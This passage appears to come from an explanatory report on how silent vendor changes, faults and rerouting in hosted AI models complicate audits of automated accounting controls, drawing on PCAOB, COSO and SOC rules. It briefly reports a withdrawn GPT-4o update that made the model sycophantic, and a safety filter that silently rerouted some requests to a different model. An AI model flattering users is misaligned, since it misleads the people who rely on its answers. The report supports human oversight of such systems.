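Vendors can also redirect individual requests. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user who had requested GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, posted a response from 12 February 2026 whose model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The likely reason is a safety measure. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company's system may flag requests as potentially risky cybersecurity work, that it sometimes flags legitimate or unrelated ones by mistake, and that API request logs show which model replied after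 a reroute. Users can verify their identity to get wider access, but one participant in the thread had done so and was still being rerouted. A supplier's invoice for penetration testing, a legitimate service in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems, might conceivably trigger such a filter.

### Faults in the servers

In August and September 2025, three separate faults on Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail. The case is relevant here because no one had decided to change the model.

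The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that would accept much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some customers were affected far more than the average. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

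On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which occasionally assigned high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The most instructive fault for accounting appeared after Anthropic removed a workaround in late August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Since December 2024, the workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the highest-scoring options for the next token quickly, and the bug sometimes made that method lose the top one. Whether this happened depended on the batch size and even on which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on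 the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model has little chance to recover when its whole reply is an account number. If a bug drops the most probable token while the model is writing 6140, the company may get 6150, which is a valid code for the wrong account.

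Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, described two of the faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first began. By then, Anthropic had already begun deploying the fix for the routing fault. The company said it had opened an incident the week before the notice. Calling a dated snapshot didn't help because the faults were not in the model weights. A customer who suspected trouble could have moved to Claude on Amazon or Google, where the two faults unrelated to routing did not occur.

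Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had already reported similar serving bugs that summer, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. OpenAI's image-encoding bug of September 2026 was also similar, except that it was the repair that changed the answers.

### How long the changes lasted

| Change | Cause | Days until the vendor began to reverse or fix it | Would a dated snapshot have avoided it? |
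|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | Intended update | 4 | Yes, for API customers |
| Gemini 03-25 preview, May 2025 | Redirect | Not reversed on the Gemini API | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 routing, August 2025 | Fault | 30 | No |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Fault | 8 | No |
| Claude Code reasoning default, March 2026 | Intended update | 34 | No |
| Claude Code discarded reasoning, March 2026 | Fault | 15 | No |
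| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Intended update | 4 | No |

Every change that the vendor reversed lasted five weeks or less, so quarterly tests could miss it. For example, a company that tested its invoice model on 30 June and 30 September 2025 could have had good results both times and missed the entire episode at Anthropic.

In the 30 days before Anthropic began deploying the routing fix, the invoice company would have coded and posted about 11,000 invoices worth $22 million. At the initial rate of 0.8%, 88 of them would have gone to the wrong servers, and more after 29 August. Most of those would probably have ended up in the right account. But repairing the server doesn't correct entries already in the ledger, and a customer can't identify its misrouted requests from Anthropic's percentages.

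### Did any of this reach the accounts?

The harm documented in these sources was broken applications, worse answers and unusable benchmark results. None of the sources reports a silent update that led to a regulator's finding, a disclosed material weakness or a misstatement in a company's accounts.

A lack of public reports of silent model updates causing accounting errors is weak evidence that none have. Vendors write up their own faults but don't see their customers' ledgers. Developers tend to post on forums when an application fails visibly, and a few extra invoices in the wrong account don't produce an error message.

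Even a customer who suspects a change has trouble proving it. In the thread *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a customer described using Google's model to categorize and score short audio clips in batches of 33. The customer had not changed the settings, including a temperature of zero, since 15 April, but the answers had recently become less consistent. The cause might have been a new model, a fault, or the clips themselves. The customer could only ask Google whether it had replaced the model between 6 July and 6 August.

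Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety reports. Eight kept public changelogs, but these recorded launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Six had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. An accountant who found a cluster of miscoded invoices from August would have little reason to suspect the vendor, and would most likely correct the entries and assume they were ordinary errors.

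## Can an auditor rely on a model that "has not changed"?

An auditor can rely on a hosted model's work, but only by testing it again each year and at several points within the year. For ordinary software, under US audit rules, an auditor may carry forward the last full test of an automated control if the control has not changed since. The invoice company's auditor cannot do this because neither the company nor the auditor can verify that the vendor has not changed the model.

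### Why one test can cover a whole year

Auditors test most controls every year, even at companies where nothing seems to have changed. Staff guidance in the PCAOB's *Auditing Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005) explains that people make mistakes, grow complacent and get distracted, so a control that worked last year may not work now. Software isn't prone to these lapses, and a program that multiplies price by quantity on an invoice, one of the staff's examples, will keep doing so "in exactly the same manner until the program is changed".

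An auditor can therefore test an automated control once and rely on it for the year. *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, by Toshkoff and Sacramone, describes such a test for the three-way match, which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The tester inspects the tolerance, the largest difference the system will accept, and then runs one case that should pass and one that should fail.

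British auditors work the same way. ISA (UK) 330, a standard from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), cites the "inherent consistency of IT processing". Under this standard, auditors can expect an automated control to behave consistently unless someone changes the application, including any tables, files or other permanent data it uses. The IAASB, an international board, proposed revisions to the parent standard, which it writes, on 5 August (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final text.

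Insight Magazine, published by the Illinois CPA Society, gives the example of someone raising the tolerance in a three-way match from $50 to $50,000 for a while and then changing it back. A test before or after that period would find nothing wrong, so the auditor may need to test the control more than once. A silent model update creates a similar problem, except that the company can look up who is able to edit its own tolerance but not who is able to edit the vendor's model.

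### Carrying the test into the next year

Benchmarking, in the audit sense, extends the reduction in testing from one year to several. The auditor fully tests an automated control once to set a baseline, then in later years checks only that the control has not changed. Paragraphs .B28 to .B33 of AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing ICFR, set out the rules, which closely follow the 2005 guidance.

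Paragraph .B28 allows benchmarking for entirely automated controls, again because software is not prone to human failings. The invoice model qualifies on the wording, since no clerk handles the invoice. If a clerk reviews the invoices that the software flags, that review doesn't qualify. Compact's *Benchmarking IT Application Controls* calls this an IT-dependent manual control, and the auditor has to sample the manual part whether or not the software changes.

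Paragraph .B29 sets two conditions. The ITGCs must be effective and continue to be tested, and the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline.

The invoice company's own ITGCs work, but others may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, says that ITGCs may need to extend to the AI model itself and that an outside provider may perform some of them. The company cannot show its auditor anything about the controls the vendor performs.

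Verifying that nothing changed is harder still. The PCAOB lets auditors vary the evidence they collect, depending partly on how strong the company's change controls are. The invoice company's controls are strong, but they don't cover the vendor's changes, so their strength doesn't justify a less thorough check.

According to paragraph .B30, an automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters outside the program, as the interest calculation depends on its rate table. For the invoice model, these include the prompt and the list of ledger accounts, which the company can lock. They also include the vendor's system prompt, filters and default settings, which are outside the company's control.

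Paragraph .B31 gives three factors that make a control more or less suitable for benchmarking.

| Factor | Three-way match program | Hosted invoice model |
|---|---|---|
| How well the control matches one defined program | A named routine in the accounting system | A prompt and a model identifier, behind which the vendor can change several layers |
| How stable the application is | The company's own release log shows few changes | The vendor's changelog records launches and prices better than changes in behaviour |
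| Whether a reliable report of compilation dates exists | The system can list them | No such report reaches the customer |

A program's compilation date shows when someone last converted its source code into a form that a computer can run. If the three-way match program's compilation date is earlier than the auditor's last test, it is the program the auditor tested. The date in a snapshot's name, however, identifies only a version of the model.

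In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a fault by removing a workaround from its serving software. A list of dates for that software would presumably have shown a new build, but customers had only the model identifiers, which stayed the same.

In the invoice process, the company's own program builds the request, checks that the reply is a valid account number and posts the invoice. It is ordinary software with a release log and compilation dates, so an auditor could still benchmark it and keep the yearly testing for the model's choice of account.

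### How long a baseline lasts

Paragraph .B33 requires the auditor to set a new baseline after a period that depends on factors such as the strength of the IT controls, any changes to the program, the consequences of an error, and changes in the business. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes every amount in a file is positive and stops working when credits begin to appear. The invoice model could likewise fail without any update if, for instance, the company started importing goods and received customs bills unlike anything in the January test.

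The PCAOB sets no fixed interval for retesting a control that has not changed. Toshkoff and Sacramone say that companies generally use three years, or less if the configuration changes significantly. ISA (UK) 330 allows up to three years, except for controls that address a significant risk.

Hosted models rarely last through a three-year benchmarking cycle. Microsoft, for example, gives models on Azure a standard life of 18 months. Suppose the company tests a new model in January 2026, the month of its release. Under that cycle, the auditor would skip the full test in 2027 and 2028. But the model retires in July 2027, and its replacement needs a full test. Even if the model met every other condition, benchmarking would save at most one test, and the auditor would have to test the replacement that same year.

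When a vendor announces a replacement, the company can prepare the new baseline in advance. UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo centre that studies the assurance of information systems, advises companies to treat a vendor's model update like any other significant system change by testing the outputs, documenting the comparison, and confirming before release that the behaviour they rely on is preserved. This advice is sound for announced updates, but EY observes that vendor releases and model updates often happen outside the usual assessment cycles and without formal escalation, so the people responsible for the control may not hear of a change even when the vendor has announced it.

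### When the customer can't see the source code

Paragraph .B32 seems to favour hosted models. It says that benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example when the vendor does not let customers access or modify the source code. The invoice company's vendor allows neither, so on a quick reading the model is an ideal candidate for benchmarking.

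The example comes almost word for word from the 2005 guidance, and it suited packaged software of that period. A company installed the software on its own machines and received only the compiled program, which its programmers couldn't edit. A new version from the vendor had no effect until the company installed it through its own change control. Only the company's staff could have altered the program unnoticed, and the lack of source code prevented them from doing so.

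The invoice company's staff can't alter the model either, but the vendor can, because the model runs on the vendor's servers and the customer doesn't have to install new versions. The customer's lack of access doesn't prevent these changes, and it makes them harder to notice.

Paragraph .B32 applies when the possibility of program changes is remote, and inaccessible source code is only an example of when that might be so. Customers can't access a hosted model's source code, but the possibility of changes isn't remote. Even Anthropic, which makes a firm promise about its model weights, reserves the right to change the software around them. An auditor who quotes .B32 accurately to support benchmarking the model could therefore still be wrong.

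The difficulty predates AI, because it affects any accounting software that a vendor runs and updates on its own servers. For such software, auditors can often use an independent report on the vendor's controls. An amended AS 2201 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the amendments change only paragraph .09 and add paragraph .99, so the wording of .B32 will stay the same for now.

### Do a pinned snapshot and a log prove that nothing changed?

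The best argument for benchmarking a hosted model starts from .B29, which does not prescribe the form of the evidence. The company could pin a dated snapshot, keep the vendor's written commitment not to alter it, and log the model name returned in each reply. At year end, the auditor would search the 125,000 log entries for any other name.

Log fields of this kind revealed Google's Gemini redirect in 2025 and OpenAI's rerouting in 2026, so they are worth having. A clean log would also show that the company's own engineers had not switched models. Such a log, combined with a firm commitment from the vendor, is reasonable evidence that the weights stayed the same.

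A clean log is much weaker evidence about the other layers. A company that sent scanned invoices to the OpenAI models with the image-encoding bug would have had a clean log before and after the repair. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field might have covered more, but its codes changed too often to be useful to an auditor.

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) affect how an auditor should treat such a log. They add paragraph .10A to AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence. The paragraph covers information that a company received from an outside source and gives to the auditor electronically, such as purchase orders and shipping documents. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose year ends on 31 December, they first apply to the 2026 audit.

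The auditor first has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. Then the auditor can either test whether the company modified the information or test the controls over its handling, including IT general controls where applicable.

A logged model name appears to fit this description. The auditor could compare a selection of log entries with the vendor's original replies, if the company kept them. But .10A addresses the risk that the company altered the information, and the bigger doubt here is how much the vendor's label covers. Paragraph .07, also amended, ties the relevance of evidence to the objective of the control being tested. Even if a log accurately records every label the vendor sent, it can be weak evidence that the filters and serving software stayed the same.

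The amendments also leave it unclear which rules apply. The PCAOB says it did not aim them at specific artificial intelligence issues. One commenter asked how .10A fits with the existing rules on information from service organisations, the outside companies whose services form part of a customer's financial information system. The board deferred that subject to a separate project. If a model vendor counts as a service organisation, the older rules may govern the log instead of .10A.

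Pinning and logging therefore give the auditor a reason to treat the model as less risky, and perhaps to test fewer invoices, but not to skip the test.

### Testing the model again each year

An auditor can still rely on the model without benchmarking. Benchmarking is optional under AS 2201, and auditors rely on manual controls that they test every year. But the auditor has to test the control directly, because a lack of errors in the accounts doesn't show that a control works.

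According to the PCAOB, re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again, ordinarily gives more evidence than any other type of test. For the invoice model, an accountant could select some invoices, choose the account for each without seeing the model's answer, and compare the results with the ledger. The smaller the rise in errors that would matter, the more invoices the accountant would need to check.

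The comparison has to use the account that the model chose at the time. If the auditor gives the model a June invoice in December, the reply shows what the December configuration does. The company therefore needs to keep each original invoice, the model's reply and the account it posted to. With those records, the auditor can judge how the model performed in June without knowing whether the vendor changed anything afterwards.

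The selection should also cover the whole year, because the auditor gives two opinions. The opinion on ICFR describes the controls on the last day of the financial year, and its evidence may come from only part of the year. The opinion on the accounts covers all twelve months. If the auditor wants to rely on the invoice model and check fewer entries in detail, the PCAOB requires evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance. If the vendor introduced a fault in June and repaired it in July, the ICFR opinion could still be right even though the June entries were wrong.

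Under ISA (UK) 330, when a company uses substantially different controls at different times, the auditor considers each one separately. The auditor can do this if the company replaced its invoice software on 1 July and has a change ticket to prove it. After a silent update, nobody at the company knows when one control ended and the next began.

Auditors often test controls before year end and then update the results, a step called roll-forward. In the 2005 guidance's example of a daily programmed control, the auditor tests through September and covers the remaining months by asking staff and observing the process. AS 2201 says that asking might be enough where the risk is low. At the invoice company, the staff would honestly say that nothing had changed, so the auditor should test some invoices from October to December instead.

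All this takes more work than benchmarking, mainly because someone has to read each selected invoice. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) lists other ways to validate AI output, including performance testing, monitoring through data analytics, and comparing several models' answers. Asking a second model takes little effort and can pick out invoices that deserve a person's attention, but both models may be wrong even when they agree.

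The company could also stop relying on the model's answers. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes a control framework that the PCAOB cites as a suitable basis for assessing ICFR. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists model drift and rapid configuration changes among the risks to reliable reporting.

According to BDO's explanation of COSO, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the output without sufficiently redoing or independently validating the work. If the system suggests invoice matches and an employee redoes each one and documents the review, management is not relying on the system, and the IT general controls over the model matter much less. Redoing the matches for 500 invoices a day would cancel most of the benefit of using a model, so full review is more practical for a small group,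 such as the largest invoices.

### Different answers from an unchanged model

Even if the vendor could prove it had changed nothing all year, a single test would not be enough. The 2005 guidance assumes an unchanged program always does the same thing, which is often untrue of a hosted model. One test of the borderline pump invoice would probably return "repair" and would not show the auditor that the model classifies it as equipment a few times in 100.

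This is a problem for the test of one, but the auditor can still rely on the model. An effective control may fail occasionally, which is why controls performed by clerks can pass. The auditor needs to estimate how often the model is wrong and judge whether the errors could add up to a material misstatement. .B29 does not rule out using that error rate as a baseline, but carrying it forward would still require evidence that the model had not changed.

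Eliminating run-to-run variation would also help show whether a model has changed. If a vendor served a model so that identical requests always got identical replies, the company could resend its January test invoices in December, and any different answer would prove that something had changed. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since an update might affect only kinds of invoice that the test left out. With today's hosted models, a different answer in December may just be run-to-run variation.

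## Who must control a change that the vendor makes?

The customer must control the change. A US-listed company can pay a vendor to do part of its accounting, but its managers are still responsible for the controls over that part, and its auditor still has to examine them. For payroll and similar services, the managers and the auditor can rely on an independent report about the vendor's controls. Model vendors' reports mostly cover security, so a company that uses a hosted model has to get most of its evidence by checking the model's answers.

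### When a vendor counts as a service organisation

Companies outsourced accounting work long before AI. The PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the standard for auditing companies that do this, sets the test for whether an outside firm is a service organisation. A firm can qualify by affecting the automated or manual procedures its customer uses to initiate, record, process or report transactions.

The invoice company's model assigns each invoice to an account, so its vendor qualifies under the standard's wording. The standard's examples include firms that service mortgages and firms that supply packaged software along with the technology to run it. It makes an exception for a provider that only carries out transactions the client has specifically authorised, such as a bank clearing a cheque. The exception doesn't fit here because the model, unlike the bank, makes an accounting decision when it classifies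 $2,000 as an expense or an asset.

The test depends on how the service affects the customer, even if the vendor sells text to millions of customers, keeps no accounting records and doesn't know which requests contain invoices. The PCAOB has no standard specific to AI, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, though the office of the PCAOB's chief auditor is setting up a formal process for answering novel questions about AI. For now, each auditor has to judge whether a service meets the test.

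If the vendor does qualify, its service becomes part of the customer's own ICFR, and the PCAOB tells the auditor to take the vendor's activities into account when deciding what evidence to collect. The importance of the vendor's own controls depends partly on how closely the two firms' work is linked. The invoice company sends each invoice, gets a reply and posts the entry itself, so it can check replies before or after posting. If a vendor's AI agent instead collected invoices from suppliers, coded them and posted them straight to the ledger, the company might have no practical way to apply its own controls, and it would depend much more on the vendor's.

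Many companies never deal directly with a model vendor because the model is built into accounting software they buy from another firm. The PCAOB's *AI 18* (AI here means auditing interpretation) covers service organisations that use other service organisations. A report on the software firm's controls may leave out the model vendor's controls. The customer then has to look elsewhere for evidence about the model, and it may not know which model the software uses.

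### What a SOC report proves

The PCAOB accepts three sources of evidence that controls over outsourced work are effective: a report from the vendor's auditor, tests at the vendor by the customer's auditor, and tests of the customer's controls over the vendor's work. A vendor with thousands of business customers is unlikely to let each customer's auditor inspect its servers, which in practice rules out the second source.

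The usual report from a vendor's auditor is a SOC 1 (system and organization controls) report. Accountants prepare it with the help of *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2025), a guide from the AICPA, the main US professional body for accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed and in place on one date, but provides no evidence that they worked. A Type 2 report adds the auditor's tests, the results, and an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a stated period. Only a Type 2 report can therefore reduce the other testing that the customer's auditor does.

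Suppose a model vendor obtained a Type 2 report stating that its staff test and approve every change before release. The vendor's auditor would have checked a sample of changes for test results and signatures, much as the invoice company's auditor does for a change to the $5,000 limit. A clean opinion would give reasonable assurance that the engineers followed the vendor's procedure, but it would not show that the model coded invoices the same way after a change. OpenAI tested and approved the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025, and an auditor sampling that release might well have found nothing wrong with the paperwork.

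KPMG describes SOC 2 reports as suited to services where security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy matters to customers, while SOC 1 reports deal with controls over financial reporting. Model vendors typically offer SOC 2. OpenAI's report current in April 2026, for example, covered its API platform and the business versions of ChatGPT for the first half of 2025. These reports are useful evidence about who can access the vendor's systems and whether its staff follow a change procedure. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is closer to the invoice company's question, but a vendor can leave that category out.

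Amazon, Microsoft and Google also issue SOC 1 reports on their cloud platforms. A company that uses a model through one of these platforms should check whether the report covers the model service, and whether any of the tested controls apply to changes to the model itself or only to the servers and accounts around it. No major model vendor appears to offer an auditor's opinion on whether a model's answers stayed the same.

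This may improve. The AICPA last revised the SOC 2 criteria in November 2022 and had added none specific to AI by the spring of 2026, but KPMG's webcast *The future of SOC reporting* covers forthcoming criteria that should address AI. The webcast also covers AICPA updates on when a vendor's use of AI matters to its customers' financial reporting, and it lists model reliability among the risks.

Even a good SOC 1 report leaves work for the customer. The vendor's auditor may say that the vendor's controls achieve their purpose only if customers apply certain controls of their own, and the customer's auditor then has to check that the customer applies them. A payroll processor might assume that each customer reviews its list of employees. A model vendor would probably assume that customers pin a snapshot, read retirement notices and test the model's answers, which would leave the invoice company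 to handle most of the problem of silent updates.

### The months after the report period

A vendor's report rarely covers a period that ends on the last day of the customer's financial year. A company with a December 2025 year end that relied on OpenAI's report for January to June 2025 would have had no coverage for July to December.

Under paragraph .B24 of AS 2201, if this gap is significant, the auditor should ask the company's managers whether they have identified changes in the vendor's controls since the report period. Signs suggested by the PCAOB include vendor announcements, new contacts at the vendor, differences in its reports or data, revised contracts or service levels, and errors in its processing. The auditor also considers whether other audit work points to a change. The need for further evidence grows with the length of the gap, the importance of the service, and any errors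 or changes found. The auditor might then review the company's own checks, ask the vendor for specific information through the company, request extra work from the vendor's auditor, or visit the vendor.

These questions concern the vendor's controls, but a vendor can replace an entire model without changing any of them, because its engineers would follow the same release procedure as before. The most useful of the PCAOB's signs are differences in the data received and errors in processing. Managers can answer from evidence if the company tracks what share of invoices goes to each account, but not if they only read the vendor's emails.

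That leaves the customer's own controls over the vendor's work, which need nothing from the vendor. *AS 2601* gives the example of a company that outsources its payroll and recalculates some of the wages itself. The auditor can test that recalculation instead of the payroll firm's controls. Similarly, the invoice company's staff can code some invoices independently and investigate any differences.

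If an auditor can't get enough evidence by any means, the PCAOB requires the auditor to qualify the opinion on the accounts or decline to give one. That is unlikely here, because the auditor can read the invoices.

### COSO on changes that the vendor makes

Most US-listed companies assess their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) against the 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework. COSO's February 2026 guidance applies each principle to generative AI, and three of them directly concern changes that vendors make.

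COSO's Principle 9 requires an organisation to identify and analyse significant changes. For generative AI, COSO includes changes to the model's architecture, training data, prompts, search connections and safety filters. The organisation should re-evaluate the risk of these changes "before, not after, they affect operations". COSO explicitly applies this to vendor-driven changes, which it says may call for notification duties or independent verification.

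Under Principle 11, which covers general controls over technology, COSO wants companies to treat models and their configurations like any other IT asset, with restricted access, documented approvals and change management. Where the AI affects something significant, the company should keep enough records to support an audit, including logs of prompts and outputs, the model version and the settings.

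Principle 17, on evaluating deficiencies, lists root causes for companies to look for, including vendor changes and model changes made outside change control. An accountant investigating a cluster of miscoded invoices therefore has a reason to ask whether the vendor changed the model.

Principle 9 is the hardest to follow because a company can't assess a silent update before it takes effect, as it can an announced one. COSO recognises that models can change "sometimes without visible notice" but doesn't explain how a customer could act first. In its only worked case of a harmful vendor update, the customer acts afterwards. A legal team was using AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts when a vendor's update to the software that reads scanned pages made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours.

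That outcome depended on finding the fault early and having an old version to return to, both of which the invoice company may lack. A quarterly check can find a fault up to three months after it starts, by which time the company would have coded more than 30,000 invoices. A customer who has moved to a new snapshot can return to the previous one until the vendor retires it, but can't reverse a change to the vendor's filters or serving software.

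COSO's sample inventory entry for invoice extraction also falls short of COSO's own advice. It records the model as "third-party (GPT-4o)". OpenAI used that name as an alias, so an auditor could not have determined from the entry which snapshot was in use.

### When management relies on the model

How much evidence a company needs depends on what COSO calls AI reliance. Its working definition is that management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's outputs as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or operating effectively. COSO gives a pair of examples:

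- Reliance: the AI matches journal entries (individual postings to the ledger) to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output.
- Non-reliance: the AI suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items, then documents the review and approval.

When management relies on the AI, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other ICFR control. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, have a clear rationale for its sampling, resolve exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If management does not rely on the AI, the evidence can be proportionately lighter.

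The invoice company posts the model's choices without review, so it relies on the model. It can document its prompt and the snapshot's name, but not the vendor's side of the configuration.

The words "or a sample" in COSO's example make it hard to tell whether a company is relying on the model. Suppose the company's staff recoded 25 of the 500 invoices every day. Under the example, that might count as non-reliance, though the other 475 would reach the ledger with only the model's coding. If the model's error rate rose by one percentage point, the staff would see about one extra error every four working days. The definition, however, suggests that this is reliance, because management would still depend on the model's outputs for most of the evidence.

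BDO is stricter. Its example of non-reliance doesn't mention a sample, and its version of the definition depends on whether management sufficiently redid or validated the work. COSO's wording doesn't include that condition, but it's an improvement because it requires the checking to be adequate. A company that wants the lighter evidence should agree on the sample size with its auditor before the year begins.

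Crowe, another accounting firm, also separates AI that only helps staff work faster from AI whose outputs management relies on, in its *AI for ICFR*. There is now agreement on this distinction, but not on which category a partly checked process belongs in.

### How audit firms and regulators read the duty

The firms agree that responsibility stays with the company and differ mainly on what the company should do about it.

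KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) states that a company that uses a service organisation remains responsible for its internal control over financial reporting, even though it doesn't control every aspect of the tool. In KPMG's sample controls over program changes, business or IT staff test and approve each change before it reaches the live system. This works for a new prompt, but a vendor's change to a hosted model never passes through the customer's release process. KPMG's suggestion to detect drift by continuously measuring performance against set thresholds is more useful for silent updates, although it attributes drift to changes in the data a model receives, not to vendors' updates.

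In its 2026 commentary on COSO, KPMG stresses that the new guidance is neither an update to the 2013 framework nor a set of required controls. KPMG also says that a company that changes an AI's design to fix a problem should ask whether the problem was a control deficiency. If the invoice company rewrote its prompt in July because prepayments had started going to the wrong account, the rewrite would fix the problem from July onwards, but the company should still ask whether the errors in June were due to a control deficiency.

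BDO divides the IT general controls between the company and its providers, component by component. The auditor considers the vendor's foundation model (a general-purpose model that many customers share) separately from the software that feeds it data and acts on its replies. This division fits a hosted model better than KPMG's sample controls do, but it helps only if the provider will supply evidence about the controls it is responsible for.

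Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* emphasises monitoring. It argues for moving from point-in-time assurance to continuous checks on transaction volumes, transaction sizes and how often staff override the AI. It also recommends that companies oversee generative AI at their service organisations and agree early with their auditors on what will count as enough evidence. Deloitte's approach suits silent updates best because nothing alerts anyone to run a test when the model changes. An override rate is not very informative, however, if staff see only a few of the invoices.

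Schellman, a firm that carries out SOC examinations, goes furthest by advising against using AI to directly support the generation of financial statements, on the grounds that they must be right every time. That standard is stricter than the law, which requires ICFR to provide only reasonable assurance.

The SEC has asked about vendors but has not written rules for them. *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in June 2025 an acting deputy chief accountant named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards. A year later, another deputy chief accountant, Michal Dusza, asked what assurance a company gets from its providers about the AI in their services. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) quotes Dusza as saying that the pace of change made prescriptive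 guidance hard to write and that reminders were more likely.

In a formal statement on AI on 3 December 2026, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said that management remains responsible for the accuracy of the accounts and the effectiveness of internal control, and can't transfer that responsibility to a technology vendor. This summary relies on a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). According to Hohl, companies should strengthen human review while a system's reliability is unproven. They may later check fewer outputs in real time, but they can't remove human oversight. He regards excessive reliance on AI tools as a failure of accountability.

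Hohl's position settles who is accountable for a silent update, but it doesn't answer Dusza's question about providers. A company can be fully accountable for a change and still have no way to learn that it happened.

### What a contract can add

COSO mentions notification duties, which suggests setting them in the vendor contract. Five contract terms would help the invoice company most, but vendors' standard terms and practices only partly provide them.

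| Term | What it would give the company | What vendors usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to test before the change takes effect | Notice of retirements, from weeks to months; Anthropic, for one, reserves the right to change routing, filters and sampling behind a fixed name |
| Snapshot lifetime | One model for a whole financial year | An earliest retirement date or standard lifespan from some vendors, only a notice period from others |
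| Parallel running | The same invoices through the old and new models before the switch | Often possible while both are on sale, but Azure moved some customers to a model they couldn't yet use in the same type of deployment |
| Right to test | Permission to run tests, keep the results and show them to the auditor | Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it |
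| Notice of faults | The dates of a fault and a list of affected requests | Public notices, which can come weeks late and give only overall percentages |

The restrictions on benchmarking are probably meant for published comparisons and competitors, so a private check on the company's own invoices is unlikely to cause trouble. Getting the vendor's written agreement would still be sensible, especially if an outside auditor will see the results.

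A notice clause should cover changes to filters, hidden instructions and serving software as well as weights. Notice of faults also helps companies correct affected work. After the routing fault in August 2025, a list of misrouted requests would have let a company recheck perhaps a hundred invoices instead of 11,000.

Most customers have little power to negotiate any of this. If each of the invoice company's 125,000 invoices used 2,000 tokens and the vendor charged $2 per million tokens, the year's coding would cost $500. A vendor is unlikely to write a special contract for $500, let alone accept liability for $2.5 million of miscoded invoices. Buying through an accounting-software firm or a cloud company may help, since a large buyer can ask for terms on behalf of many customers.

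Companies are also working on the question together through FEI, an association of finance executives. FEI has published an AI framework for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), written by its committee of controllers and chief accounting officers. According to the framework, companies are adopting AI in financial reporting without established ways to decide which tools fall under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules or to validate their outputs.

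### Should vendors give assurance on their changes?

The argument for leaving the whole risk with the customer is stronger than it first looks. The law makes the customer responsible for the certificate, and only the customer knows how a change affects its accounts. The customer can also test whether its own invoices are coded correctly, which is what matters, without knowing anything about the vendor's servers. Payroll customers have long been able to check their results in the same way.

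But a payroll customer knows the processor's rules and can usually recalculate a wage exactly. The invoice company can't recalculate a model's reply, and only the vendor knows when something changed. Relying on customers alone also makes thousands of companies run similar tests to find a date the vendor has already logged. SOC 1 reports are meant to avoid this kind of duplication. One auditor examines the vendor, and many customers' auditors use the result.

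Vendor assurance wouldn't release anyone from responsibility. The PCAOB doesn't allow the customer's auditor to cite the vendor's auditor as partly responsible for the opinion on the accounts. Nor could a vendor's auditor certify that a model codes every customer's invoices correctly. An independent firm could also assess how well a model performs, which KPMG calls third-party validation. COSO recommends this especially for systems from outside the organization, but an assessment in March doesn't cover a change in June unless the firm repeats it.

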